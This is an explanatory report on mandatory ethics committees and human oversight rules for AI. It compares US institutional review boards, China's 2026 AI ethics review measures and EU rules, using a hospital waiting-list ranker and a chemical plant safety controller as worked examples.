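# Mandatory Ethics Committees and Human Oversight Rules for AI: How They Work and Whether They Prevent Harm

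## What the two tools are and how they are meant to prevent harm

An ethics committee reviews planned projects on ethical grounds and can approve them, require changes or refuse them. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. Committee review developed in medical research, and the legal requirement for a human check comes largely from European data protection law. Legislators have since applied both to AI. China's 2026 measures require committee review before certain AI projects can go ahead. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which carry stricter legal duties because of how they are used, for example in hiring or credit. Many organisations also use checklists and audits, whether or not the law requires them.

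### A hospital buys a ranking system

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to order a clinic's long waiting list. The system ranks patients by how badly they are likely to fare without treatment, which it estimates from their records. It could harm patients in several ways. If it learned from records of who received care in the past, it may rank people who rarely saw a doctor too low. It may work well at first but badly by its third year because the hospital now serves a different population. It will also sometimes be wrong about an individual patient.

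An ethics committee would act before the software ranks anyone. Its members would read the plan, ask whose records the vendor used for testing and what the hospital will tell patients, and then vote. They might approve the software on condition that it first runs silently for three months alongside the existing list. A human reviewer would come in later and check individual cases. For example, a doctor might see a woman with failing kidneys ranked fortieth that morning and move her up. A reviewer's decision to reject or change the system's recommendation is called an override. Separately, the installation team would use a checklist to confirm that someone has tried the software on the hospital's own patients and that staff know whom to call when it fails. A year later, an outside auditor might take several thousand rankings from the logs and compare how long equally ill patients from different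 districts waited.

| Tool | Who judges | At what moment | With what power | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | A group that includes people from outside the project | Before the project starts, sometimes again at intervals | Approve, require changes, refuse | Minutes and a written decision |
| Human oversight | A person with the job of watching the system | While the system runs | Change or reject an output, or stop the system | A log of outputs and overrides, if the hospital keeps one |
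| Checklist | The people doing the work | At fixed steps in the work | None over anyone else | The completed form |
| Audit | Someone outside the responsible team | Usually after the system has run for a while | Report findings, on which others may or may not act | A report against set criteria |

The most fully developed legal form of the ethics committee is the American institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects. An IRB needs at least five members of varied backgrounds. Under *IRB review of research* (2020), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), approval normally requires a majority of the members at a meeting, and at least one member present must have mainly non-scientific concerns. A board that refuses a project must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. A single experienced member can approve low-risk work, but only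 the full board can refuse it.

Two limits of this model matter for the hospital. First, the board must weigh risks to the research subjects against the expected benefits, but under the same rule it should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. It could therefore consider the risks to patients in a trial of the ranking software, but not what would happen to waiting lists if every hospital in the state adopted it. The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50* (2024) reports that a study of 22 countries found this exclusion only in the United States. Second, the board reviews only research, so it may never see the purchase if the hospital treats it as an ordinary improvement in care.

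The reviewer's position is less fixed. A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor who must sign every ranking. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, such as a nurse who follows on a screen as the software books appointments. If the human does nothing, the software's choice stands in the second case, while in the first the patient gets no appointment until someone reviews the decision.

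Usage varies, though. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as "in the loop", including some people whom others would describe as "on the loop". They don't require the person to be good at the job, because the law often gives people this job without making sure they can do it. They list nine roles that such a person might serve, which include correcting errors, slowing a process down, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and carrying the responsibility. A doctor who is really there to take the blame could fulfil that role without ever correcting a ranking.

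Oversight can also cover many decisions at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can use patient reports to force retraining. The designer's and compliance officer's work is much like an audit, except that they can change the system.

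### Control before harm and liability after it

Instead of requiring ethics committees and human oversight, a legislator could let a hospital install whatever AI it likes and make the hospital pay damages if someone is harmed. The prospect of paying would give the hospital a reason to be careful.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that bear on whether liability is enough: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Invented figures can illustrate the second and third. Suppose a careless installation has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so a $50,000 precaution that removes the risk is worth its price. But if victims bring a successful claim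 only one time in five, the hospital's expected bill is $20,000, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. A small vendor with only $200,000 to lose has the same expected bill even if every victim sues and wins.

AI makes it more likely that those responsible for harm will escape liability. The woman in fortieth place may not know that software put her there, let alone that a better design would have put her tenth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, calls it uncertain whether existing liability law can cope, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and partly because responsibility is divided among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Harm can also be spread across many people. A two-week delay for each of five thousand patients might cause several deaths in total while giving hardly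 any one patient a case that a lawyer would take. And compensation cannot undo a death or a lasting injury. These are the main reasons for wanting a check before harm occurs.

Liability still has a role, because regulation also falls short. Shavell (1983) showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that the regulator knows too little about the risk to set the right precaution, and he favoured using both. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly argues that under AI rules, even sophisticated advance classification of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once a system is in use. This objection seems to apply both to novel systems and to those that resemble existing ones. It is stronger against the committee, which sees a plan, than against the doctor, who sees the software at work.

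The two approaches also affect each other. A court can make someone pay only if it can trace the harm, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a record of what a system decided and did as the precondition for any liability rule to work. The committee's minutes and the override log are records of this kind. But liability can also distort oversight. Crootof and colleagues point out that a car maker has a reason to hand control to the driver just before a crash, since the driver is then more likely to be blamed. US road-safety investigators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. These cases do not prove a motive, but a driver who takes over that late can do little to prevent harm.

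### Where the tools came from

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study at Tuskegee, Alabama, to record the natural course of syphilis in African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men. The study continued until the Associated Press exposed it in 1972. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), an advisory panel then urged Congress to create a permanent body with power over at least all federally supported research on people.

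Congress chose a more modest approach. The National Research Act, *Public Law 93-348* (1974), required institutions seeking health research grants to show that they had set up their own review board "to protect the rights of the human subjects". Many already had one, and researchers preferred local review to federal direction. At first the requirement covered only research under the federal health department. Other agencies joined a shared set of rules, the Common Rule, in 1991. The committee model therefore reflects a compromise, since the review board is often part of the institution that wants the project to go ahead.

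The European rules on human oversight trace back to France in the 1970s, when the press revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's records on every citizen through a single identifier. The law that followed in 1978 barred public bodies and private firms from judging a person's conduct solely by automated processing. It also barred courts from using even computer support based on a profile of the person. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) cites the parliamentary report, in which legislators accepted that humans make mistakes but feared that decisions would lose their humane character, and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

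The EU adopted the idea in its 1995 Data Protection Directive and then in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions (those made without meaningful human involvement) that significantly affect them. While drafting the directive, the European Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, an early description of what psychologists call automation bias. This was an awkward problem for the law, because its main protection against automated decisions was human involvement.

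The harms at Tuskegee were bodily injury and deception, whereas the French rule was at least as much about who is accountable for a decision. A hospital could address that concern by having a doctor explain each ranking and take responsibility for it, even if no patient received better treatment as a result.

### Following the rule and reducing the harm

Process measures record whether a procedure was carried out, such as whether the committee met, five members voted and a doctor signed every list. Outcome measures record whether harm fell, such as whether fewer patients died on the waiting list or were treated too late. Gaube and colleagues define oversight by its outcome, judging it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, a signature is weak evidence that oversight works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) likewise argues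 that having an overseer for software agents does not guarantee reliable oversight.

The 1974 Act told a national commission to consider ways of evaluating the performance of American review boards. Almost fifty years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two responsible agencies inspect boards for compliance with the regulations but had never assessed how well the reviews protect people. There were about 2,300 boards, yet one agency averaged 133 inspections a year and the other aimed for three or four routine ones. An undercover test that GAO reported in 2009 examined the quality of review more directly. Investigators submitted a protocol for a made-up medical device to three independent boards, and one approved it. Three boards are too few to give a failure rate, but inspecting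 the boards' minutes would not have revealed the problem.

Showing that a tool works requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Suppose the software in the doctor example ranks 1,000 patients and gets 60 badly wrong. The doctor changes 50 rankings. Of these changes, 25 correct an error, 20 spoil a correct ranking, and five replace one error with another, so the number of bad rankings falls from 60 to 55. The log shows full compliance and an active, independent-minded reviewer, but it would look the same if slightly worse luck had made the number rise.

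To learn which of these is happening, the hospital could introduce the review in a randomly chosen half of its clinics and follow the patients in both halves. Comparing this year with last year is cheaper but gives much weaker evidence, since the vendor may have updated the software in between. It would also help to know how doctors do without the software, because a review can improve on the software alone and still leave patients worse off than they were under the old waiting list.

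The comparison is harder for committees. When a committee refuses a project, there are no patient outcomes to show whether the system would have helped or harmed people. Researchers may also fix a plan before submitting it because they know a committee will read it, so a committee can prevent harm without changing any proposals. A study would need to compare similar projects with and without review, but a law that requires review of every project leaves no unreviewed projects to compare. GAO adds that nobody has validated measures of a board's effectiveness, and that boards work alongside sponsors, investigators and regulators, so it would be unclear which of them had caused a fall in harm.

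## How a required ethics committee reviews an AI project

China has the most comprehensive law on ethics committees for AI. The *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other government bodies, cover a project from the application to the regular checks after approval. They build on the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which apply to all fields of science and govern whatever the 2026 measures leave out, such as the committee's size and the majority it needs.

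The 2026 measures were issued on 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, according to the official text. Some summaries give the date of issue as 3 April, which is when MIIT announced the measures, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported.

In a hypothetical example, a private chemical company wants to develop a controller for the safety equipment at a solvent plant. The controller will read several hundred sensors and automatically close valves, vent gas and cut the power to a reactor. There is a human on the loop, meaning operators can watch the controller and step in, but they would have only seconds to do so. A late shutdown could kill workers, and an unnecessary one could also cause an accident if pressure builds up behind a closed valve.

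### Who needs a review and who needs a committee

The 2026 measures cover AI research, technology development and similar work in mainland China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The plant controller would need review in China because it could endanger workers, but an American IRB would probably never see it because the project has no research subjects. The rules are less clear for organisations that only use AI. A hospital that buys finished software to rank its waiting list is not obviously doing research or development, so the purchase might not be reviewed in either country.

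Under the 2023 measures, a company's researchers first assess the ethical risks of their own project, using a method the committee has written. If they find that the project requires review, the person in charge applies for it. A team that underestimates its risks may therefore never apply.

Under Article 4 of the 2023 measures, an organisation that works in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI must have its own committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations that need reviews may set one up if their circumstances call for it. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which contains an unofficial translation, overstates this duty by saying that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must establish a committee. Article 9 of the new rules does look that broad at first, but it requires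 them to establish committees in line with Article 4.

AI developers seem to be required to have a committee only if they work in sensitive areas; for others it is optional. The cross-reference to Article 4 could instead concern only how to run a committee, since that article also covers staff, offices and independence. But Article 9 repeats those requirements, so it would not need to borrow them. Article 12 also provides a route for organisations without a committee, which makes more sense if some developers don't need one. Neither set of measures defines "sensitive", so companies have some room to argue that their work doesn't qualify. The chemical company would have little room to do so, because its controller could harm workers.

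If a project falls under the measures, an organisation that has no committee, or whose committee isn't up to the task, must commission a review from an AI ethics review and service centre. So must a developer who belongs to no organisation. Provincial authorities and ministries can set up these centres within existing institutions, with full-time staff and under official supervision. The centres also offer training and advice. A centre may not carry out both the first review and the later expert re-examination of the same project, but Article 11 does not prohibit it from advising a company and then reviewing that company's application, which is a conflict of interest.

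### The application

The engineer in charge of the controller has to submit a project plan, a risk assessment with plans for handling the risks, and a signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The project plan covers the project's purpose, the people and institutions involved, its funding, how the algorithms work, where the data come from, how the company will test the system, what product it expects to make and who will use it. For the controller, the data might be eight years of sensor logs, plus simulated accidents because the plant has had few real ones.

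The risk documents must include a way to notice new dangers early and a plan for emergencies. Because the committee reviews the project before work begins, much of the documentation describes tests the company hasn't run yet. The committee can ask whether 10,000 simulated gas leaks are a good test, but it can't know how the controller will handle them.

If documents are missing, the committee must list all of them at once so that the applicant does not have to resubmit repeatedly. Once it accepts the application, it chooses a general, simplified or emergency procedure based on how likely and severe the risks are and how urgent the case is. The controller needs the general procedure, which requires a meeting.

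### The meeting and the six criteria

Under the 2023 measures, the full committee has at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. At least five must attend, and between them they must cover AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee may invite an expert on chemical plant safety who has no direct interest in the project, but the expert cannot vote.

A decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, whereas American boards need only a majority. The 2026 measures don't repeat the two-thirds rule, but Article 35 carries it over from the 2023 measures. When five members attend, four have to agree, so two can block an approval. A refusal also needs two-thirds, and neither set of measures covers a three-to-two split.

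Article 15 gives the committee six areas to examine.

| Area | What the committee considers | A question it might ask about the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks | How many accidents would faster shutdowns prevent, and how many might false alarms cause? |
| Fairness | Choice of training data, design of the system, safeguards against discrimination and exploitation | Do the data cover the older buildings where contract workers spend their shifts? |
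| Controllability and trustworthiness | Performance in extreme conditions, users' ability to intervene, monitoring and emergency plans | Can an operator stop a wrong shutdown, and what happens if half the sensors fail? |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of the system's purpose, logic and risks, and technical means of explaining it | Will the operator see which readings triggered the shutdown? |
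| Traceability | Logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems, and the qualifications of the staff | Could an investigator reconstruct the minute before an explosion? |
| Privacy | Protection of private data during collection, storage and use | Do the cameras that look for smoke also record workers' faces? |

Unlike an American board, a Chinese committee must look beyond the research itself to the project's social value and its contribution to sustainable development. Under the third area, the committee can also address human oversight before the system is built, when a manual stop is still easy to add.

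The list is weak because it contains no thresholds. It doesn't help a committee decide whether one false shutdown a month is acceptable, and two competent committees could reach opposite decisions about the same controller. The economist Jiang Xiaojuan raised the general problem at the founding conference of China's national society for science and technology ethics in November 2026. According to Liu (2026), in *Uniting Interdisciplinary Strength to Serve National Ethics Governance*, Jiang argued that ethical demands are hard to put into practice because they come with principles but no concrete standards of measurement.

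More specific guidance has begun to appear for some fields. A medical subcommittee of the national ethics commission wrote guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging, which the science ministry published on 27 August 2026. Liu (2026), in *From Advocating Principles to Detailed Guidance*, reports that under the guidelines researchers should repeat their tests across different devices, hospitals and groups of patients, and that sensitivity and specificity should reach a suitable standard. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. A committee can check whether researchers repeated the tests, but it must still decide what standard is suitable. On 1 December, Xinhua's *China Issues Ethics Guidance on Developing Intelligent Robots* (2026) reported guidance for robotics.

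### The decision and the appeal

The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to approve the project, require changes and a new review, or refuse it. In complicated cases it can extend the deadline, but it must state the new date. If the committee accepts the company's application on 1 June, its decision is normally due by 1 July.

Suppose the committee sends the plan back on 25 June because it does not show how an operator could stop a wrong shutdown. The company does not yet have permission to start work. The Geopolitechs translation calls this decision "approval after modification", which would mean the company could make the change and start. But the Chinese text requires another review, as does *Strengthening Ethics Governance of AI Science and Technology* (2026), an explanation from MIIT's science and technology department. The 2023 measures list approval with modifications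 as a fourth option. The 2026 list no longer names it, but is worded loosely enough that committees might still use it.

A committee must give reasons when it refuses a project and suggest revisions when it wants changes. The applicant then has three working days to appeal, which is very little time to answer a technical objection. The appeal goes back to the same committee or service centre, which must make a new decision within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient. The measures provide no appeal to anyone else. Workers at the plant can't appeal against an approval, although anyone may report a violation of the rules to the company or the authorities.

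The company adds a manual stop that an operator can reach in two seconds and submits the revised plan in July instead of appealing. On 5 August, four of the five members vote for it.

### Re-examination by outside experts

For most projects the committee's approval would be the end of the matter. The controller needs a second approval because it belongs to one of three kinds of project on the list for expert re-examination:

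- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

These categories were already on the 2023 list, along with four kinds of biomedical research, so the controller would have needed re-examination at any time since December 2023.

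The list is short by European standards. Software that sorts job applicants is a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, but it does not clearly belong to any of the three Chinese categories. The measures also do not define "highly autonomous". A company could perhaps avoid the second review by having an employee confirm each of the system's decisions, even if the employee never rejects one. This would be difficult for the controller, which has to act within seconds, but easy for software that ranks patients.

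The applicant is a private company, so it applies to the provincial authority. Companies owned by the central government apply to the relevant ministry, as do universities, hospitals and research institutes directly under central bodies. The authority appoints at least five experts, none of whom may sit on the committee that carried out the first review, and has 30 days to reply. If the company applies on 10 August, it should have an answer by 9 September. The authority can delegate this work to a service centre.

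The experts review the committee's opinion rather than starting again. They check that it complies with the law and assesses the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably. They are also supposed to consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science, which might make them more lenient towards a project of national importance. They can question both the committee and the developers. The result can only be approval or disapproval, and two-thirds of all the experts have to support it.

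The committee then makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion. The wording doesn't expressly rule out approving a project against their advice. But under the 2023 measures it is a violation to carry out a listed project that has not passed both reviews, so in practice the experts seem to have a veto. They see only projects that the committee has approved, so they can correct a mistaken approval but not a mistaken refusal.

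### When another procedure replaces re-examination

Article 26 exempts some projects from expert re-examination. China already requires registration, filing or official approval for some AI services, including recommendation algorithms, generative AI and deep synthesis (software that produces or alters images, voices and other media). A project subject to such a procedure does not need re-examination if compliance with ethical requirements is a condition of approval or part of what the regulator supervises. MIIT's department presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

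This makes sense if the other regulator examines the same risks with similar care, since two government reviews of one chatbot might cost a lot and add little. But the measures set no minimum standard for the ethical part of the other procedure. Filing may also come later than re-examination would. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, for instance, require providers to file within ten working days of starting a service, when development is over.

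The exception could remove many projects from the second category on the list, since the filing rules are aimed at services that can influence public opinion. These projects still need the committee's own review. The exception also does not help the chemical company. Its plant's equipment may need a safety certificate, but this would replace re-examination only if the certification included ethical compliance.

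### After approval

Suppose the committee gives final approval on 15 September, three and a half months after it accepted the first application. The company then has 30 days to register the project on a national platform, with its plan and the results of both reviews. It must also report on the project by 31 March each year.

The committee must generally follow up at least every six months because the controller is a listed project, while the usual limit for other projects is 12 months. Under the 2023 measures, a follow-up covers how far the company has carried out or changed its plan, whether the safeguards are in place, and whether the risks have changed. The project's leader must report such changes without waiting for the next follow-up. The committee can suspend or end the project. If the company decided to install the controller at a plant with a more dangerous process, it might have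 to repeat both reviews.

Follow-up is the committee's first chance to see test results, including false shutdowns and missed leaks, and so to have evidence about the system as well as the plan. The measures do not require the committee to test the controller or visit the plant, so it depends heavily on what the company reports. They also do not make clear how long follow-up continues after the development project ends and the product is in use.

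Companies that break the rules face investigation and penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. The 2026 measures set no fines of their own. Violations listed in the 2023 measures include forging documents, starting without approval, and going beyond what the committee approved. Committee members can also face penalties, for example if they help falsify an application or neglect their duties.

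### The faster procedures

The simplified procedure covers projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, small changes to approved plans that don't worsen the balance of risks and benefits, and follow-up of projects without major changes. Two members can approve a case on their own, but it goes to a full meeting if they disagree, have doubts or reach a negative conclusion. American boards have a similar arrangement for low-risk research.

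It is reasonable not to require five people to approve a new brand of sensor. The follow-up provision is more worrying. It does not exclude listed projects, so two members could apparently handle the six-monthly checks on the controller as long as the company reported no major change. A gradual decline in accuracy is not a change to the plan, and it could easily go unnoticed.

An emergency review, used for events such as epidemics or major accidents, should normally take no more than 72 hours in total. For a listed project, the committee should finish its part within 36 hours. That leaves roughly 36 hours for the outside experts, because the 2023 measures count their re-examination towards the 72. If the government wanted the controller at once after explosions at several plants, the committee and the experts would have three days for work that normally takes up to two months. The 2023 measures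 forbid using an emergency as an excuse to lower the standards of review, but less time will probably still mean less scrutiny.

### How the measures changed from the draft

MIIT published its draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), on 7 August 2025. The consultation closed on 22 September, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert. The quorum, the 30-day limit, the deadlines for appeals and the three listed kinds of project stayed the same.

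The final version is stricter about institutions than the draft. The draft required only organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to have a committee, so a company could have argued that it lacked the staff or the money. The duty now depends on how sensitive the research is. The final version also bans a service centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project. It makes privacy a separate area of review, which it was not among the draft's five areas.

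In other respects, the final version is less demanding. The draft required the risk assessment to cover misuse and abuse of the technology as well as its intended use, but the final text mentions only the risks of the expected application. The chemical company could therefore leave out what would happen if an intruder took over the controller, unless a committee member raised the matter under controllability. This seems a serious gap for a system that can vent gas. The draft also called for records good enough to identify who was responsible when something went wrong, while the final text calls for traceable records without mentioning that purpose.

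### What has happened since April 2026

MIIT started a pilot soon after announcing the measures. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported on 9 May that it would begin in provinces and province-level cities that host national AI pilot zones. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, gives more detail. The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November. Each province nominated one or two cities, which were to set up committees and service centres, carry out reviews and collect cases. Provincial authorities had to complete at least three expert re-examinations during the pilot, and the programme overall was to produce more than five standards.

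The ministry told a press conference on 26 August that it was organising ethics reviews and related services in several cities (Jiang, *MIIT Is Organising AI Ethics Reviews in Several Cities*, 2026). Companies have also been setting up committees. The social networking company Soul App set one up in June (The Paper, *Soul App Establishes an AI Ethics and Governance Committee*, 2026), though it is unclear whether it did so because of the measures.

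As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published information on how many committees have registered under the measures, how many service centres have opened, how many projects reviewers have refused, or whether anyone has received a penalty. The authorities should have much of this information, because committees and listed projects must register on the national platform and MIIT tracked the pilot monthly. The pilot cities must also send the ministry summary reports, which may fill some of the gaps if it publishes them.

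Even complete figures of this kind would show only that the process was followed. A province could meet its target by approving three projects after superficial reviews. SESEC reports that high-performing regions will receive recognition, favourable policies and funding. This gives officials a good reason to complete reviews and write standards, but not necessarily to identify projects that should not go ahead.

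In Zhang (2026), *AI and Ethics*, Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities and social sciences institute at Guangzhou Medical University, says the ability of ethics committees varies between institutions. Liu says members may not know enough about a new technology, and wants committees without the right specialist to hire an independent adviser. This is an expert's impression from medicine rather than a measurement. If it also holds for AI committees, a weak committee's approval could let a joint project go ahead at every participating organisation, because the 2026 measures let them accept one another's reviews.

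### South Korea and EU research grants

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes ethics committees optional. Article 28 allows organisations to set up a private, autonomous committee to help them follow ethical principles. A Korean company could develop the same controller without one. The Act imposes other duties for AI that may seriously affect life and safety, but none of them requires a committee's approval.

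The EU requires ethics review for projects funded by Horizon Europe, its main research programme. Applicants first complete an ethics self-assessment. Ethics experts then help to screen the proposals, and those with serious or complex problems get a fuller assessment. The grant agreement can require changes or further approvals, and the European Commission must reject or end a project that proves ethically unacceptable. A company that loses its grant can still fund the work itself if no other law forbids it, unlike the Chinese chemical company, which needs approval regardless of who pays.

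## Who sits on the committee and whether it can say no

The chemical company in the Chinese example sets up the committee that will decide on its controller. It picks the members, gives them an office and staff, and pays those who are its employees. One of its engineers might have to vote on the project in August and ask the same managers for a promotion in December. Knowing this can affect whether she votes to refuse the project, even if the managers never threaten her.

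American boards have a similar problem. GAO found that 56% of them were at universities, which also receive money from the research under review. Federal rules bar members from reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest, such as a job with its sponsor, but don't require anyone to manage the university's own interest in seeing the study approved. Some members also break the rule for individuals. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members. Among those with conflicts, 20% did not always disclose them and 25% had voted on a study despite having one.

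### Boards that sell reviews

A sponsor can instead use an independent board, which isn't part of any organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Its members don't work for the researcher's employer. But the board gets its income from the organisations that send it studies, and an organisation that dislikes its decisions can send the next study elsewhere.

These boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO, although they made up only about 2% of American boards. Part of the rise may be temporary, because the pandemic restricted research at universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021. Growth in industry-funded trials and federal policies that encourage or require a single board to review a study for all its sites also contributed.

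Private equity firms helped concentrate the business by buying independent boards and merging them. In 2021, two groups backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in GAO's data. If one of them became too lenient, that would affect far more patients than a bad decision at one university.

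Customers value speed, and independent boards seem to provide it. Two of them told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two boards inside institutions reported about 18 weeks. Four boards are a tiny sample, and the difference could be harmless, since independent boards often meet every week and pay their members, while universities tend to rely on busy volunteers. Still, most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that investors' interest in profit or speed might draw attention away from harm to research subjects. Others said the investors had brought better-trained staff.

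The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, found problems serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards from 2010 to 2021, compared with 4% of all its board inspections. Its warning letters most often concerned inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, so the difference is weak evidence that independent boards approved more dangerous studies.

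An FDA inspector reads up to three research plans during an inspection. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research supported by the federal health department, uses teams of eight to ten people who read 30 to 50 studies and sit in on one or two meetings. But over those 12 years the office inspected only about 5% of the boards it oversees. It completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations.

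GAO reports in an update that independent boards made up less than 5% of the boards the FDA selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024, although they reviewed about half of the research the FDA regulates. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times the current number. As of GAO's latest dated updates, in mid-2024, the agencies had not fully carried out any of its four recommendations.

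### The fictitious device

Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that, for their undercover test, GAO's investigators had invented a medical device company, forged a researcher's credentials and written a plan to test a healing product on women after surgery. The product matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators based it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market.

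The investigators chose three independent boards that required little initial paperwork. The one that approved the plan did so unanimously after minor edits, and it described the device in its records as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told this board that the FDA had already cleared the device. Nobody at the board checked, although a search of the FDA's online database would have shown no clearance.

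The other two boards rejected the plan. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and one of its employees later called the plan "junk". A member of the other board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Both were also independent boards, which depend on customers, so reviewers can still refuse the customers they depend on.

ProPublica identified the board that approved the plan as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that Coast soon announced it would close once other boards had taken over its studies. A careless board can therefore lose its business, but Coast did so only after government investigators had deceived it.

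The test also showed that a sponsor needs only one approval, a weakness that good boards can't fix on their own. Suppose one board in ten would approve a dangerous plan. A sponsor that doesn't have to disclose earlier refusals could try five boards at random and have a 41% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

GAO also created a fake board, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. The board could legally have agreed without registering with any federal agency, because the research was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product. GAO registered the board anyway, and the federal health department listed it in its online directory without checking whether it was genuine.

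### What the usual remedies can fix

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Outside members | Some votes come from people whose careers don't depend on the organisation | The organisation usually picks them, and they may defer to its experts |
| Protected terms | Managers can't remove a member for an unwelcome vote | Managers can choose someone more agreeable when the term ends |
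| Separate funding | A refusal doesn't cost the reviewers their fee | Whoever sets the budget can still cut it |
| Publication | Outsiders can see when an organisation ignores advice | Trade secrets stay out, and members may become less frank |
| Inspection by a regulator | Someone with legal powers can find missing records and undeclared conflicts | Visits are rare, and good records can describe a bad decision |

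Adding outside members is the most common remedy and the most closely studied. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) examined 38 studies from around the world and found that members from outside science and the institution tend to concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for everything else. American rules require a board to have a member with no ties to the institution, but they make this reliance easier by letting the board vote when that member is absent.

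A company could thus satisfy an outside-member rule by appointing a philosopher who never questions the engineers' tests. Giving the outsider a more specific job might help. In one study in the review, non-scientists on ethics boards felt they lacked expertise, while members of community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their own communities. For the plant controller, this suggests appointing someone to speak for the contract workers rather than for the public in general. But the evidence is thin, and Tumilty and colleagues found little research on which mix of members works best.

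Keeping financial interests out of the board's decisions is harder. Some of the independent boards GAO interviewed bar members from owning shares in the company and keep sales staff out of meetings. This removes the most direct incentives, but the company's owners still want repeat customers. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions or better protection.

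### What AI boards can stop

American review boards at least have the legal power to refuse a study, but many AI ethics boards lack that power even when their members are independent.

| Body | Power over a product | Whether it stopped one |
|---|---|---|
| Google's external advisory council | Advice only | No; Google ended it within nine days |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | Advice only | It persuaded Axon to leave facial recognition out of its cameras for several years |
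| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Unclear |
| West Midlands Police ethics committee | Advice only | A project it had questioned ended, but mainly for another reason |

Google announced its council on 26 March 2019. Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) says it would provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work" on subjects such as facial recognition. The council's eight members were to meet four times that year. Within a week, according to Time, one had declined the invitation and staff had petitioned for the removal of another, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week* (2019) reports that staff objected to her comments about trans people and to her organisation's position on climate change. Google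 ended the council on 4 April.

The dispute was about who should sit on the council, but changing the members would not have given it more power. A commentator in MIT Technology Review argued that an ethics board needs "clear and robust institutional powers" to make a company's leaders more accountable. The company created and abolished the council within nine days, so the council would have had no protection if it had given unwelcome advice.

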